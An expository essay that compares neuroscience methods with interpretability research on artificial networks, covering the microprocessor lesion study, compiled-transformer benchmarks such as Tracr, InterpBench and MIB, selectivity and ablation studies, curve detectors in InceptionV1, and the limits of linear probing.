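Theory helped at least as much as anatomy. Jeffress described his delay lines about 40 years before Carr and Konishi measured them, and theorists proposed the ring attractor some 20 years before anyone saw the bump. Recording and stimulation were decisive because researchers already had a precise idea to test. Both ideas were confirmed in animals they weren't developed for. Jeffress was interested in human hearing, and the heading theorists were thinking about rats. This weakens the argument that the tools alone were enough to explain these systems. A laboratory that recorded from the owl's brainstem without Jeffress's idea might have reported a pattern of delays without explaining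 it.

A trained network has some of these advantages. Researchers who train a small network to track an angle know the variable and can vary it, as with the fly. With a large language model, they usually don't know which variables it uses, and some may have no name. The units in a standard layer all apply the same simple function, so researchers can't sort them by cell type and have to infer their roles from weights and activations. In most layers a unit's position also has no meaning, so the activations could form a ring of states without the units being arranged in a ring. Clear behaviour is easy to find in narrow tasks such as adding numbers, but much harder to find for something like honesty, because people disagree about what counts as honest. However, researchers have complete access to a network's weights and activations, and no one has had comparable access to an owl's brain.

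### Are these just the easy ones?

The owls and flies discussed above may be a biased sample, because neuroscientists choose animals that suit their questions. The Danish physiologist August Krogh recommended this in 1929, saying that for many problems there is an animal in which they are most convenient to study. Barn owls specialize in locating sounds, and Seelig and Jayaraman turned to insects partly because their brains are small and their neurons identifiable. The choice of circuit matters too. Kim and colleagues note that circuits near the senses have yielded deep insights, while central regions full of feedback have been harder to understand. Successful explanations enter textbooks but abandoned projects are mostly forgotten, so nobody knows how many circuits researchers have tried and failed to understand. Without that number, we can't calculate a success rate.

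People who regard the successes as real explanations can answer part of this by pointing out that a convenient animal can reveal a mechanism that turns up elsewhere. Lisa Giocomo, a neurobiologist at Stanford, told The Transmitter that work on the fly has provided some of the strongest evidence that evolution has conserved its methods of keeping track of direction. The zebrafish results support her, although they rest on how neurons respond to turning and not yet on the kind of laser experiment that settled the question in the fly. An easy subject is also a poor reason to dismiss an explanation, since geneticists learned a great deal from peas.

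But the owl example shows that such replies have limits. The owl's mechanism was clear, well tested and apparently general, yet it didn't carry over neatly to guinea pigs, which face nearly the same problem. The objection doesn't refute the claim that some evolved circuits can be understood, since one example is enough to establish that. But it considerably weakens any estimate of how much of a large network people will understand, particularly when the part that matters for safety isn't one they would have chosen for its convenience.

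Researchers could measure this bias in artificial networks, where every unit is equally accessible. They could pick parts of a network at random, decide beforehand what would count as an explanation, and publish the failures along with the successes. Neuroscientists can't easily do that with a brain, because what they choose to study depends heavily on what an electrode or a microscope can reach.

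## Testing the tools on machines whose workings are known

Neuroscientists have no known right answer against which to check what their tools find in a brain. Researchers can test the same tools on an engineered machine because they already know how it works, knowledge they call ground truth. They study the machine as if they knew nothing about it, then check whether the findings are correct. They can also measure everything in the machine, so these tests can show whether neuroscientists have mainly lacked access to the brain or good ways of analysing what they record.

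### What complete access offers

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that his access to artificial networks makes his job much easier than a neuroscientist's, though he says he knows little about neuroscience. He can record every unit in a network while it processes millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, and he can return to the same units later and find them unchanged. He can see every connection, including its strength and sign. He can also silence a unit, force it to take a chosen value, or edit a single weight.

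Researchers in different places can also study the same network. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all know one unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as a car detector. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron in someone else's animal can never record from it, and even its discoverers can usually do so only for a short time.

Another advantage of image networks is that their units repeat. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so each unit has many copies that differ only in which part of the image they cover. Olah estimates that the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct units, few enough to study one by one. Repetition helps less with language models. They also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but even a small one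 has tens of thousands of distinct units.

Neuroscientists might most envy the ability to build an input by optimisation. Suppose a unit responds to photographs of dogs. It might be detecting the head, an ear, the fur, or something else that dog photographs tend to contain. Researchers can start with random noise and keep adjusting the image to raise the unit's activation. If they end up with an eye and nothing else, the unit probably responds mainly to eyes. But they usually add constraints to keep the image looking natural, and these also affect what appears. Walker and colleagues designed images for mouse neurons in a similar way, using a network as a stand-in for the neurons. Olah points out that an image built this way may contain things that excite the stand-in but make no difference to the real neuron.

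Olah advises exploiting these advantages ruthlessly. According to an attendee's account in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays? (part 1)* (2026), he also argued to neuroscientists at the 2026 Cosyne conference that language models are easier to study than brains, so if people can't work out the models, they probably can't work out the brain. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open whether people can work out either, because complete access only helps someone who knows what to do with the measurements.

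### A chip as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience's usual analyses to a system they could observe completely and whose workings were already known. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. The Visual6502 group had removed the casings of several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and traced the wiring to produce a connectome of 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). Their simulation of the chip was accurate enough to run the original games, and it showed the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

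Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of one animal. They modelled their study on *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Yuri Lazebnik's satirical 2002 critique of molecular biology. In it, biologists obtain many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles, and try to work out which damaged component causes which fault. Lazebnik thought that people understand a system when they can repair a broken one.

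Computer engineering students learn how a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches other parts of the chip on or off. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, then puts the result in a register or in memory. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would lead anyone towards this description.

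### What the analyses found

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring. They used an algorithm they had developed for connectomes to sort the transistors around three registers into types by how they were connected. One type held stored values, two consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled the transfer of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. The types reflected real differences in the transistors' roles, although the chip has only one physical kind of transistor. This is mildly encouraging for artificial networks, whose units also look alike and differ mainly in their connections. But the types did not show what the registers are for or how the chip carries out an instruction.

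To lesion the chip, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) These effects are causal, but they don't show that the chip contains transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games whose start-up code uses a certain instruction, a transistor needed for that instruction will seem specific to Donkey Kong until someone tests a fourth game that uses it.

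Jonas and Kording then looked for tuning. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single peak like those in papers about visual cortex. They displayed five of these, knowing that none was directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because different stages of the game have both different pictures and different computations. The curves were accurate, but they did not show what the transistors do.

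The correlations were like those found in real neurons. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were only very weakly correlated, which suggests that they act independently. But a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Weak correlations can easily add up in this way. If 64 equally variable transistors have a correlation of only 0.05 between every pair, the variance of the number switching at once is

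1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15

times what it would be if they were independent. The analysis was right about the chip's strong overall coordination. Neuroscientists often hope that such statistics will tell them how neurons interact, but here the same pattern came from very simple switches.

Brain scanners and many electrodes pick up the combined activity of large numbers of neurons. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging transistor switching within five areas of the chip. The averages resembled brain recordings, with different rhythms in different areas and a strength that fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Some neuroscientists take a power law as a sign that the brain keeps itself balanced at a critical point, but a games processor is unlikely to do this. The rhythms reflected real repetition in the chip's activity, but they were by-products of the computation and gave little information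 about how signals carried information through the chip.

Granger causality tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal beyond what the second signal's own past predicts. Applied to the same averages, it correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether a result was zero. It also wrongly suggested that two independent parts of the decoder communicate in Donkey Kong and that the accumulator does not affect the registers in Pitfall. A researcher without the chip's plans could not have told which of these results were correct.

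The last analysis applied non-negative matrix factorisation to all the transistors at once. This method describes each transistor's activity as a sum of a few shared patterns over time, with no negative amounts. Jonas and Kording used six patterns, because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the patterns followed the opposite phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

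These matches were probably the study's best result, because the clock and the read-write signal are important to the chip. But both signals coordinate activity across much of the chip, so a method for finding shared patterns is likely to detect them whatever the chip is computing. The matches don't show what data the chip reads or how it uses them. Recognising the patterns also required a list of 25 labelled signals, and no such list exists for a brain.

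### Was the chip a fair test?

A processor differs from a brain in ways that could weaken the comparison. Jonas and Kording accept that neurons are noisier and more varied than transistors and have far more inputs, and that evolution works differently from a team of engineers. But they point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, because it has few modules and no noise, and they could do anything they liked to it.

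The reply is stronger when it concerns where each system stores what it can do. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's memory, and the processor would run any other program just as well, so searching the transistors for Donkey Kong is partly looking in the wrong place. A trained network stores what it has learned in its own connections, as a brain largely does, so a part may well specialise in a particular behaviour. Small changes to a network's activations also tend to have gradual effects, whereas one wrong bit can crash a processor. The misleading lesion results from the chip are therefore weak evidence about lesions in networks. These differences are a weaker defence of tuning curves, because a unit in any complicated system can vary with something it plays no part in computing.

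Another reply is that the games did not isolate a single computation. Jonas and Kording agree, and say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same operation at every step. Their simulator was also too slow for anyone to play the games for long. They simulated ten seconds of each with nobody at the controls, and most analyses covered only the beginning. Researchers who studied the owl and the fly could set the relevant variable and vary it smoothly. Nobody did the equivalent here, for example by feeding the chip chosen pairs of numbers and looking for activity that varied with their sum.

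Jonas and Kording also describe their use of the tools as naive. A careful neuroscientist who found a transistor tuned to brightness would try to change the brightness without changing the stage of the game, and the tuning might then disappear. The study therefore provides little evidence about tuning curves that researchers follow up with experiments. It provides stronger evidence against the hope that enough data and standard analyses will produce an explanation by themselves, since they did not produce one even though the data were complete.

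Jonas and Kording say that the most obvious help would have been better theories. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. This fits the history of research on the owl and the fly, where theorists described the mechanisms decades before anyone recorded them.

### Lindsay's proposal

The year before Grace Lindsay told the 2023 workshop that neuroscience was not delivering, she had suggested a remedy, which was to test its tools on artificial neural networks. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), she argues that trained networks are a better test bed than a processor because they have more in common with brains. Neuroscientists who can't explain a recording may also blame an unrecorded brain region or a chemical they didn't measure, but researchers can't do this with an artificial network, because they have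 complete access to it. Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau returned to the proposal in 2023.

Nobody knows beforehand what algorithm a trained network uses, which looks like a serious drawback. Lindsay considers it an advantage, because people who know the right answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. Tests on tidy, familiar examples also favour methods that find the kind of mechanism their inventors already had in mind. She proposes to judge a tool by whether its results lead to a prediction that a further experiment confirms. She grades the outcomes in four steps:

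1. The analysis gives a null or uninterpretable result.
2. The result is interpretable and offers some intuition, but is too vague to suggest an experiment.
3. The result is clear enough to suggest a specific experiment.
4. Researchers carry out the experiment, and it confirms the result.

By this standard, most of the findings from the chip would get no further than the second or third step.

Lindsay's example is demixed principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA looks for patterns across many units that account for as much of the variation in their activity as possible. Demixed PCA looks for patterns that each vary with only one property of the task. Suppose a network has learned to recognise handwritten digits in images with different kinds of visual noise. Researchers learn little if every pattern varies with both the digit and the noise. But if some patterns vary only with the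 digit and others only with the noise, the network seems to represent the two separately.

Researchers could test this by rebuilding the activity in that layer without the noise patterns and running the rest of the network on the result. If those patterns carry only noise, the network should recognise digits more accurately. An improvement would put the finding at the top of Lindsay's scale.

A confirmed result would show where the network keeps information about noise, but not how it recognises a seven. A negative result would be hard to interpret because later layers might already ignore the noise patterns. Removing them would then change nothing, even if demixed PCA had isolated them correctly. Lindsay's scale is useful for measuring whether a tool leads to successful predictions, but it can't show what the tool has missed.

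Her paper includes a grid of tools against networks, with entries such as "Confirmed" and "Null", but only to illustrate how researchers could present their findings. She reports no experiments of her own. She cites studies which found that strongly selective units mattered less to a trained network's performance than neuroscientists would have expected. She asks researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and to publish every outcome, because otherwise the failures will go unreported.

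Some tools are unsuited to such a test. Studies of shared noise between neurons make little sense in a network that has no noise, and Lindsay thinks brain rhythms and local averages would be difficult to reproduce properly. For other tools, she argues, a network needs only to meet the method's mathematical assumptions. This seems right as a rule about when a test is valid, but a tool may have worked in the brain because of some feature that isn't among those assumptions, such as neighbouring cells doing related jobs.

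### Networks compiled from programs

Some researchers build networks whose algorithm they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or symbol in its input. Its attention layers move information between these lists, and its other layers update each list separately. The programming language has operations that correspond to each type of layer.

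One of their programs calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are x. For the input "xacx", it first marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to and including each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler puts the marking step in an ordinary layer and the averaging step in an attention layer. The finished network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve represent the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. A tool meant to find what this network computes should find the mark and the fraction in the two numbers that hold them.

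Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained another network to work backwards from the weights to the program. It recovered the exact program for more than 30 per cent of the test networks, and more than 70 per cent of its programs did the same job as the original. So an automatic method can sometimes read a whole algorithm from a network's weights, but these networks are about the easiest case possible, because the compiler gives every variable its own place and always builds networks in the same style.

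Networks trained in the usual way are much less tidy than compiled ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and that its variables never share units. A tool might succeed on such a network for reasons that would not apply to other networks, or fail because the network is so unusual. The researchers therefore wanted networks that had learned their weights through training but still used a known algorithm.

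They achieved this by training the network's internal parts along with its answers. For example, suppose the program above is run on one input, but its marks are replaced with those it computes for a second input. The same swap is made in the part of the network that is supposed to hold the marks, and training penalises the network if its answer does not change in the same way as the program's. Gupta and colleagues found that this was not enough, because parts with no assigned role could still influence the answer. They therefore swapped those parts too, and penalised any resulting change in the answer.

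InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. Eighty-five follow compiled programs, and the other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for a language model. The networks' weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. But each network performs only one task, so it has too few variables to reproduce the crowding in a large language model, where many variables may have to share the same units.

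Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods of finding circuits automatically. One method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. It did clearly better than a method that learns which whole components to keep. Earlier work on ordinary networks had left unclear which of the two was better. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of each removal from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. The simple version did poorly, but a refined version that takes gradients at several points was highly competitive with ACDC.

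All these methods resemble lesion experiments more than recordings. They work much better than the lesions on the chip could have, partly because each network performs one isolated task and partly because the researchers swap in realistic values instead of forcing a part permanently on.

### Faithful circuits and true ones

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers four ordinary language models, whose circuits nobody knows for certain, and one model specially trained to have a known circuit. One task is to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the book to", where the answer should be Anna.

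For the ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues measure how faithful a proposed circuit is, meaning how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when they replace everything outside it with activations from a different input. Let m be how strongly a network prefers the right answer to the wrong one. Faithfulness is then

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that they have replaced every part. If the whole model scores 3, nothing scores −1 and the circuit scores 2, then f is 3/4. They calculate f for circuits of many sizes and average its distance from 1, so a perfect method would score zero.

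Because the circuit is known, they can test a method more directly by measuring how often it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. A perfect method would do this every time, and guessing would do it about half the time. The table compares this score with the faithfulness score on GPT-2, an older language model, for the task with the names.

| Method | Ranking of true connections in the known circuit (1 is best) | Distance from the full behaviour of GPT-2 (0 is best) |
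|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Swapping each connection's value in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, replacing values with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Refined attribution patching, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Refined attribution patching, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Swapping each connection in turn is the closest counterpart to a careful lesion study. It gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2, but did worse than random scores at identifying the true connections in the other model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. The method also tests each connection alone, so it can misjudge the effect of changing many together. Attribution patching with averages ranked the true connections well but gave much less faithful circuits.

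On this evidence, a good faithfulness score is not enough to show that researchers have found the circuit a model uses, yet it is usually the only evidence they have when they study an ordinary language model. The comparison doesn't prove that faithful circuits are often wrong, because the two columns come from different models and only one model has a known circuit.

### Looking for a variable that may not be there

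The benchmark also tests methods for finding a particular variable inside a model, such as the carried 1 in addition. To add 17 and 25 by hand, a person adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If a model stores the carry in some part of its activations, copying that part from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change its answer from 42 to 32.

Mueller and colleagues found results no better than chance in Gemma 2, a small Google model, and only faint signs of a carry in Meta's Llama 3.1. In the best average result, Llama gave the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time. These models may not carry at all, or they may store the carry in a form that the methods can't detect. Researchers would know which explanation was right in a compiled network, but they can't tell from a failed search in an ordinary language model.

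Other variables were easier to find. When Gemma answered multiple-choice questions, the most successful method, distributed alignment search, changed which position the model chose as the right answer in 77 per cent of tests, averaged over layers. This method has a large advantage because it learns which directions in the activations to swap by training on the researchers' own hypothesis.

A fairer comparison is between the model's plain units and the features of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Mueller and colleagues selected from both with the same procedure. On the same test, the plain units succeeded 63 per cent of the time and the features 51 per cent. Across the benchmark, the features were generally no better than plain units. This is disappointing for sparse autoencoders as a way to find variables that researchers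 have named in advance. The benchmark doesn't test whether they can reveal variables that nobody had thought of, which is a large part of their appeal.

A public competition later in 2025 produced better scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teams looking for circuits improved their results by combining several methods and by discarding connections whose effect changed direction from one sample to another. The gains are in faithfulness and performance, since none of the new entries has a score on the model with the known circuit.

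The team that looked for variables let its method combine activations in non-linear ways. In Llama, the method's success rate at changing which country the model associated with a city rose from 58 to 70 per cent, again averaged over layers. But the simpler of the team's two methods was no better than the old one at finding the carry.

Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that are not in the model. A method with enough freedom can learn to compute the variable itself, and researchers may then wrongly conclude that the model computes it. Better scores on an ordinary language model can't rule this out. To check for this error, researchers could run the method on a compiled network and see whether it finds a variable that the network's program never computes.

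## Recording: what tuning and decoding show

The simplest way to study a neuron or a unit is to change the stimulus and watch how its activity changes. Neuroscientists have done this for about a century, and the method works unchanged on artificial networks because their activations are numbers in a computer's memory. It can also mislead in artificial systems, as it did with Jonas and Kording's transistors, which had convincing tuning to brightness but played no direct part in setting it. Yet one of the best explanations of part of an artificial network began with tuning.

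### Tuning curves

A tuning curve is a neuron's or unit's response plotted against some property of the stimulus. To measure one in the visual cortex, an experimenter shows an animal a bar at one angle several times, averages the number of spikes, and repeats this for other angles. Suppose a cell fires 2 spikes a second for a horizontal bar, 10 for a bar at 30 degrees, 40 at 60 degrees and 12 for a vertical bar. The curve peaks near 60 degrees, the cell's preferred angle, and the curve's width shows how finely the cell distinguishes angles. In most artificial networks, a unit always gives the same response to the same stimulus, so one presentation of each stimulus is enough.

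Varying one property of an image at a time can rule out a wrong interpretation of what a unit detects. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units in an image network that respond when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. They respond to this difference even where there is no boundary. Because they often respond at the edges of objects, someone who looked only at photographs might call them boundary detectors.

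### A number for selectivity

Categories such as "dog" and "ship" have no natural order, so researchers often summarise a unit's preferences with an index instead of a curve. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted theirs from indices that neuroscientists use:

S = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. If activations can't be negative, S ranges from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. These three invented units show how S works.

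| Unit | Dog | Cat | Car | Ship | μ_max | μ_rest | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Unit B has the lowest score, although its average response is different for each of the four classes. Unit C has a perfect score but hardly responds. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index undervalues units with a little information about every class, and they obtained similar results with a measure without this fault.

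### Do selective units matter?

In the 2010s, researchers found many units in image networks that seemed to respond to a recognisable thing, such as dogs' heads or bicycle wheels. Some measured the match by taking the area of an image where a unit was active and the area people had labelled as, for example, a lamp, then dividing the overlap by the total area covered by either. If the unit is active over 100 pixels, the lamp covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. Text networks had such units too. The best known, reported in 2017, tracked whether a text was positive or negative. According to Leavitt and Morcos's *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a later attempt to remove it had equivocal effects on performance.

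Morcos and colleagues tested more systematically whether selective units are important. They used three networks, one for recognising handwritten digits, one for small photographs in ten classes, and one for the much more varied photographs of ImageNet. They held units at zero and measured how much performance fell. They calculated the rank correlation between this damage and selectivity, which is 1 if both put the units in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. For the digits it was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. For the small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

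Morcos and colleagues suggested that studying highly selective units might be misleading. They also warned that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as edges. This caveat is important in early layers. A unit that detects edges helps the network recognise almost everything, so it would have low class selectivity, and removing it would cause a lot of damage. Such units could produce a negative correlation between class selectivity and damage even if each had a clear and useful job.

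Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. Their network sorted photographs into 365 classes of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Such losses barely change overall accuracy because there are so many classes. If all classes are the same size, a 23-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

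For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer of this network, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy in at least one class by over 10 points. Picking out the worst-hit of 365 classes is bound to exaggerate the effect, since accuracy in each class also moves a little by chance. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units and picked out the worst-hit class in the same way, they found smaller losses, so the units did specialise to some extent.

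They also used recordings to predict the effects of removing units from new networks. They trained a classifier on three copies of the network, giving it measures of what each unit responded to and the class on which performance fell most when that unit was removed. In two further copies, trained from different random starting weights, the classifier predicted this class correctly about 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing. Most of the predictions were wrong, but this is good evidence that a unit's selectivity is informative about what it does.

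Leavitt and Morcos asked a different question, which was whether networks need selective units at all. Training normally adjusts a network to minimise a measure of its errors. They minimised

error − α × (average selectivity)

so a positive α rewarded selectivity and a negative α penalised it. In a network trained on small photographs in many classes, a moderate penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. A stronger penalty brought selectivity down to 0.12 and left accuracy about where it had started. Rewarding selectivity harmed performance even at the smallest value they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25 per cent.

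The penalty might have just moved selectivity from single units to weighted combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the most selective combinations. The ones they found also became less selective as the penalty increased, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers.

Their result shows that an image network can do without much of its class selectivity if that selectivity is limited during training. It does not show that selective units in an ordinary network contribute nothing, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that they do contribute. All of these experiments used image classifiers from 2020 or before, which are small by today's standards, and they provide little evidence about how selective the units of a current language model are.

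### Face areas and face units

Parts of the human visual cortex respond more to faces, bodies or scenes than to anything else, and so do some units in image networks. The two may still work differently. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, point out that a unit can be labelled "face-selective" whether it responds only to faces or responds to nearly everything and slightly more to faces.

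They looked for such units with the pictures neuroscientists use to locate these areas in a brain scanner. More than 30 trained networks had units that strongly preferred faces, bodies or scenes, and the preferences held for new pictures. None of 20 untrained networks met the same standard. Then they compared responses to 515 photographs that eight people had seen in a scanner. The average response of the fusiform face area, the best-known face region, had a median correlation of 0.98 between people after correction for noise. Even the best network's face units fell 0.32 short of that level. The researchers' conference abstract, *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, reports, for example, that the face area responds about as much to animal faces as to human ones and that the scene area responds less when a scene contains people, but that the networks'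 units showed neither pattern.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also used the networks to predict activity in these brain areas, and found that the predictions did not require category-selective units. This result does not show whether a network needs its face units to recognise faces. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, provides evidence that it does. When they removed category-selective units from networks that had learned from unlabelled photographs, recognition declined more for some categories than for others. A face unit may therefore have a distinct role in its own network without working like the face area in a brain.

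### Curve detectors

The most thorough explanation to come out of tuning is of units that respond to curved lines at particular angles, a much simpler feature than faces. These units are in InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which Olah and his collaborators identified a car detector. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) measured the units' responses to curves of many orientations and radii. They chose curves partly because researchers disagreed about whether units in networks represent anything meaningful, and they thought one carefully examined case would help. In *Zoom In*, an essay from the same year, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used the same units to show how several kinds of evidence can support one claim.

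Some of this evidence comes from testing what excites the units. Images optimised to excite one of them contain curves. Photographs that strongly excite a unit tend to contain curves at its preferred angle. Plain drawings of curves also excite it, even though they contain none of the wheels and faces that come with curves in photographs, and its response falls as the drawn curve turns away from the preferred angle. When researchers rotate a photograph that excites one unit, that unit's response fades and the unit for the next angle starts to respond. These tests measure only responses to inputs, so they can't show how a unit detects a curve or whether the network uses the result.

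The weights provide the missing evidence about how a unit produces its response and how later units use it. For example, one unit detects a curve shaped like the top of a circle, which slopes upwards on the left, is level in the middle and slopes downwards on the right. The unit has positive weights from earlier units that detect lines with those slopes in those places, and negative weights from units that detect the reverse slopes, which would form the bottom of a circle. Rotating this pattern of weights gives roughly the pattern for another curve detector. In later layers, the units that receive input from curve detectors respond to shapes like circles and spirals, which curve detectors would help them detect. The way curve detectors combine their inputs resembles Hubel and Wiesel's proposal for simple cells, except that here the researchers could read the wiring instead of guessing it.

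In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the algorithm for detecting curves from InceptionV1's weights, then set the weights of a new network by hand to carry it out. The new network has units that respond to curves much as InceptionV1's do, although nobody trained it on images. This is a demanding test of their explanation, because the network would probably not have worked if the researchers had misunderstood an essential step. It doesn't prove that InceptionV1 detects curves in exactly the same way, since several algorithms could detect them. But the researchers copied the main patterns in their weights from InceptionV1, so the two networks are unlikely to be using different algorithms.

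The list of detectors was still incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported detectors for angles between those the known units covered. These detectors were directions in the network's activations rather than single units, and finding them required a sparse autoencoder. Such omissions are likely when units respond to several unrelated things, so recording from one unit at a time may miss part of the family.

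Curves are also easy to study this way because an experimenter can vary their angle and radius smoothly, as with the variables in the owl and fly experiments. A sentence's sarcasm would be much harder to vary in equal steps while keeping everything else the same.

### Reading a variable from many units

Many cells together can carry a lot of information about a variable even when each cell alone carries little. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still read out what an animal's task required after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it.

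They did this by decoding, which AI researchers call probing. Researchers record activity for many inputs, label each input with the variable they care about, and train a simple classifier or regression to predict the label. A linear probe calculates

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

from the activations a₁ to aₙ, and answers yes if the total is above zero. If it is usually right about inputs that it did not train on, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The units in the next layer start from weighted sums of the same activations, so they could extract it too. A probe can't show whether they do.

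Suppose a layer has two units with activations a₁ = p + q and a₂ = p − q, and the network's output is a₁ + a₂. The output is always 2p, so q has no effect on it. But both units vary with q, so each has a clear tuning curve for it, and a probe that calculates (a₁ − a₂)/2 recovers q exactly.

This can easily happen in a trained network or a brain. Information that arrives with the input may pass through many layers because nothing removes it. A variable may also be readable because it correlates with another that the system does use.

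### Readable but unused

Researchers can decode the category of a picture from scans of much of the human visual system. In 2018, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson tested how much of this information was related to how people sorted pictures into categories. A classifier draws a boundary between two categories, and some brain responses fall much further from it than others. If people rely on a region's activity to sort pictures, they should be quicker to sort those whose responses fall far from the boundary. Distance from the boundary predicted behaviour in only some of the regions where category could be decoded. This is a correlation, so a region that passes the test may still play no part in the behaviour, like van Bree's speedometer, which tracks a car's speed without affecting it.

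Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found the same gap in networks in 2021. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences in which a grammatical property, such as the tense of the verb, did not help with the task. The researchers could still decode the property from the activations using probes, partly because the networks started with ready-made lists of numbers for each word that already contained grammatical information. In other tests, the researchers could decode properties that varied at random in the training data.

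Elazar and colleagues took a more direct approach in the same year with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained a linear probe to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from BERT's activations, and then deleted the direction the probe had used. They repeated this until no linear probe could find the property, then checked how well BERT still predicted missing words. Deleting a property that a probe could read easily didn't necessarily make BERT's predictions much worse.

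The method is simple to apply to the two-unit network. The probe for q uses the direction w = (1, −1). To delete that direction from the activations a, one calculates

a′ = a − ((a · w) / (w · w)) w

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Here a · w is 2q and w · w is 2, so the calculation takes q away from the first unit and adds it to the second. Both units become p, the probe finds nothing, and the output is still 2p. In a real network the result is less clear-cut, because deletion removes only what a linear probe can detect and may take other useful information with it.

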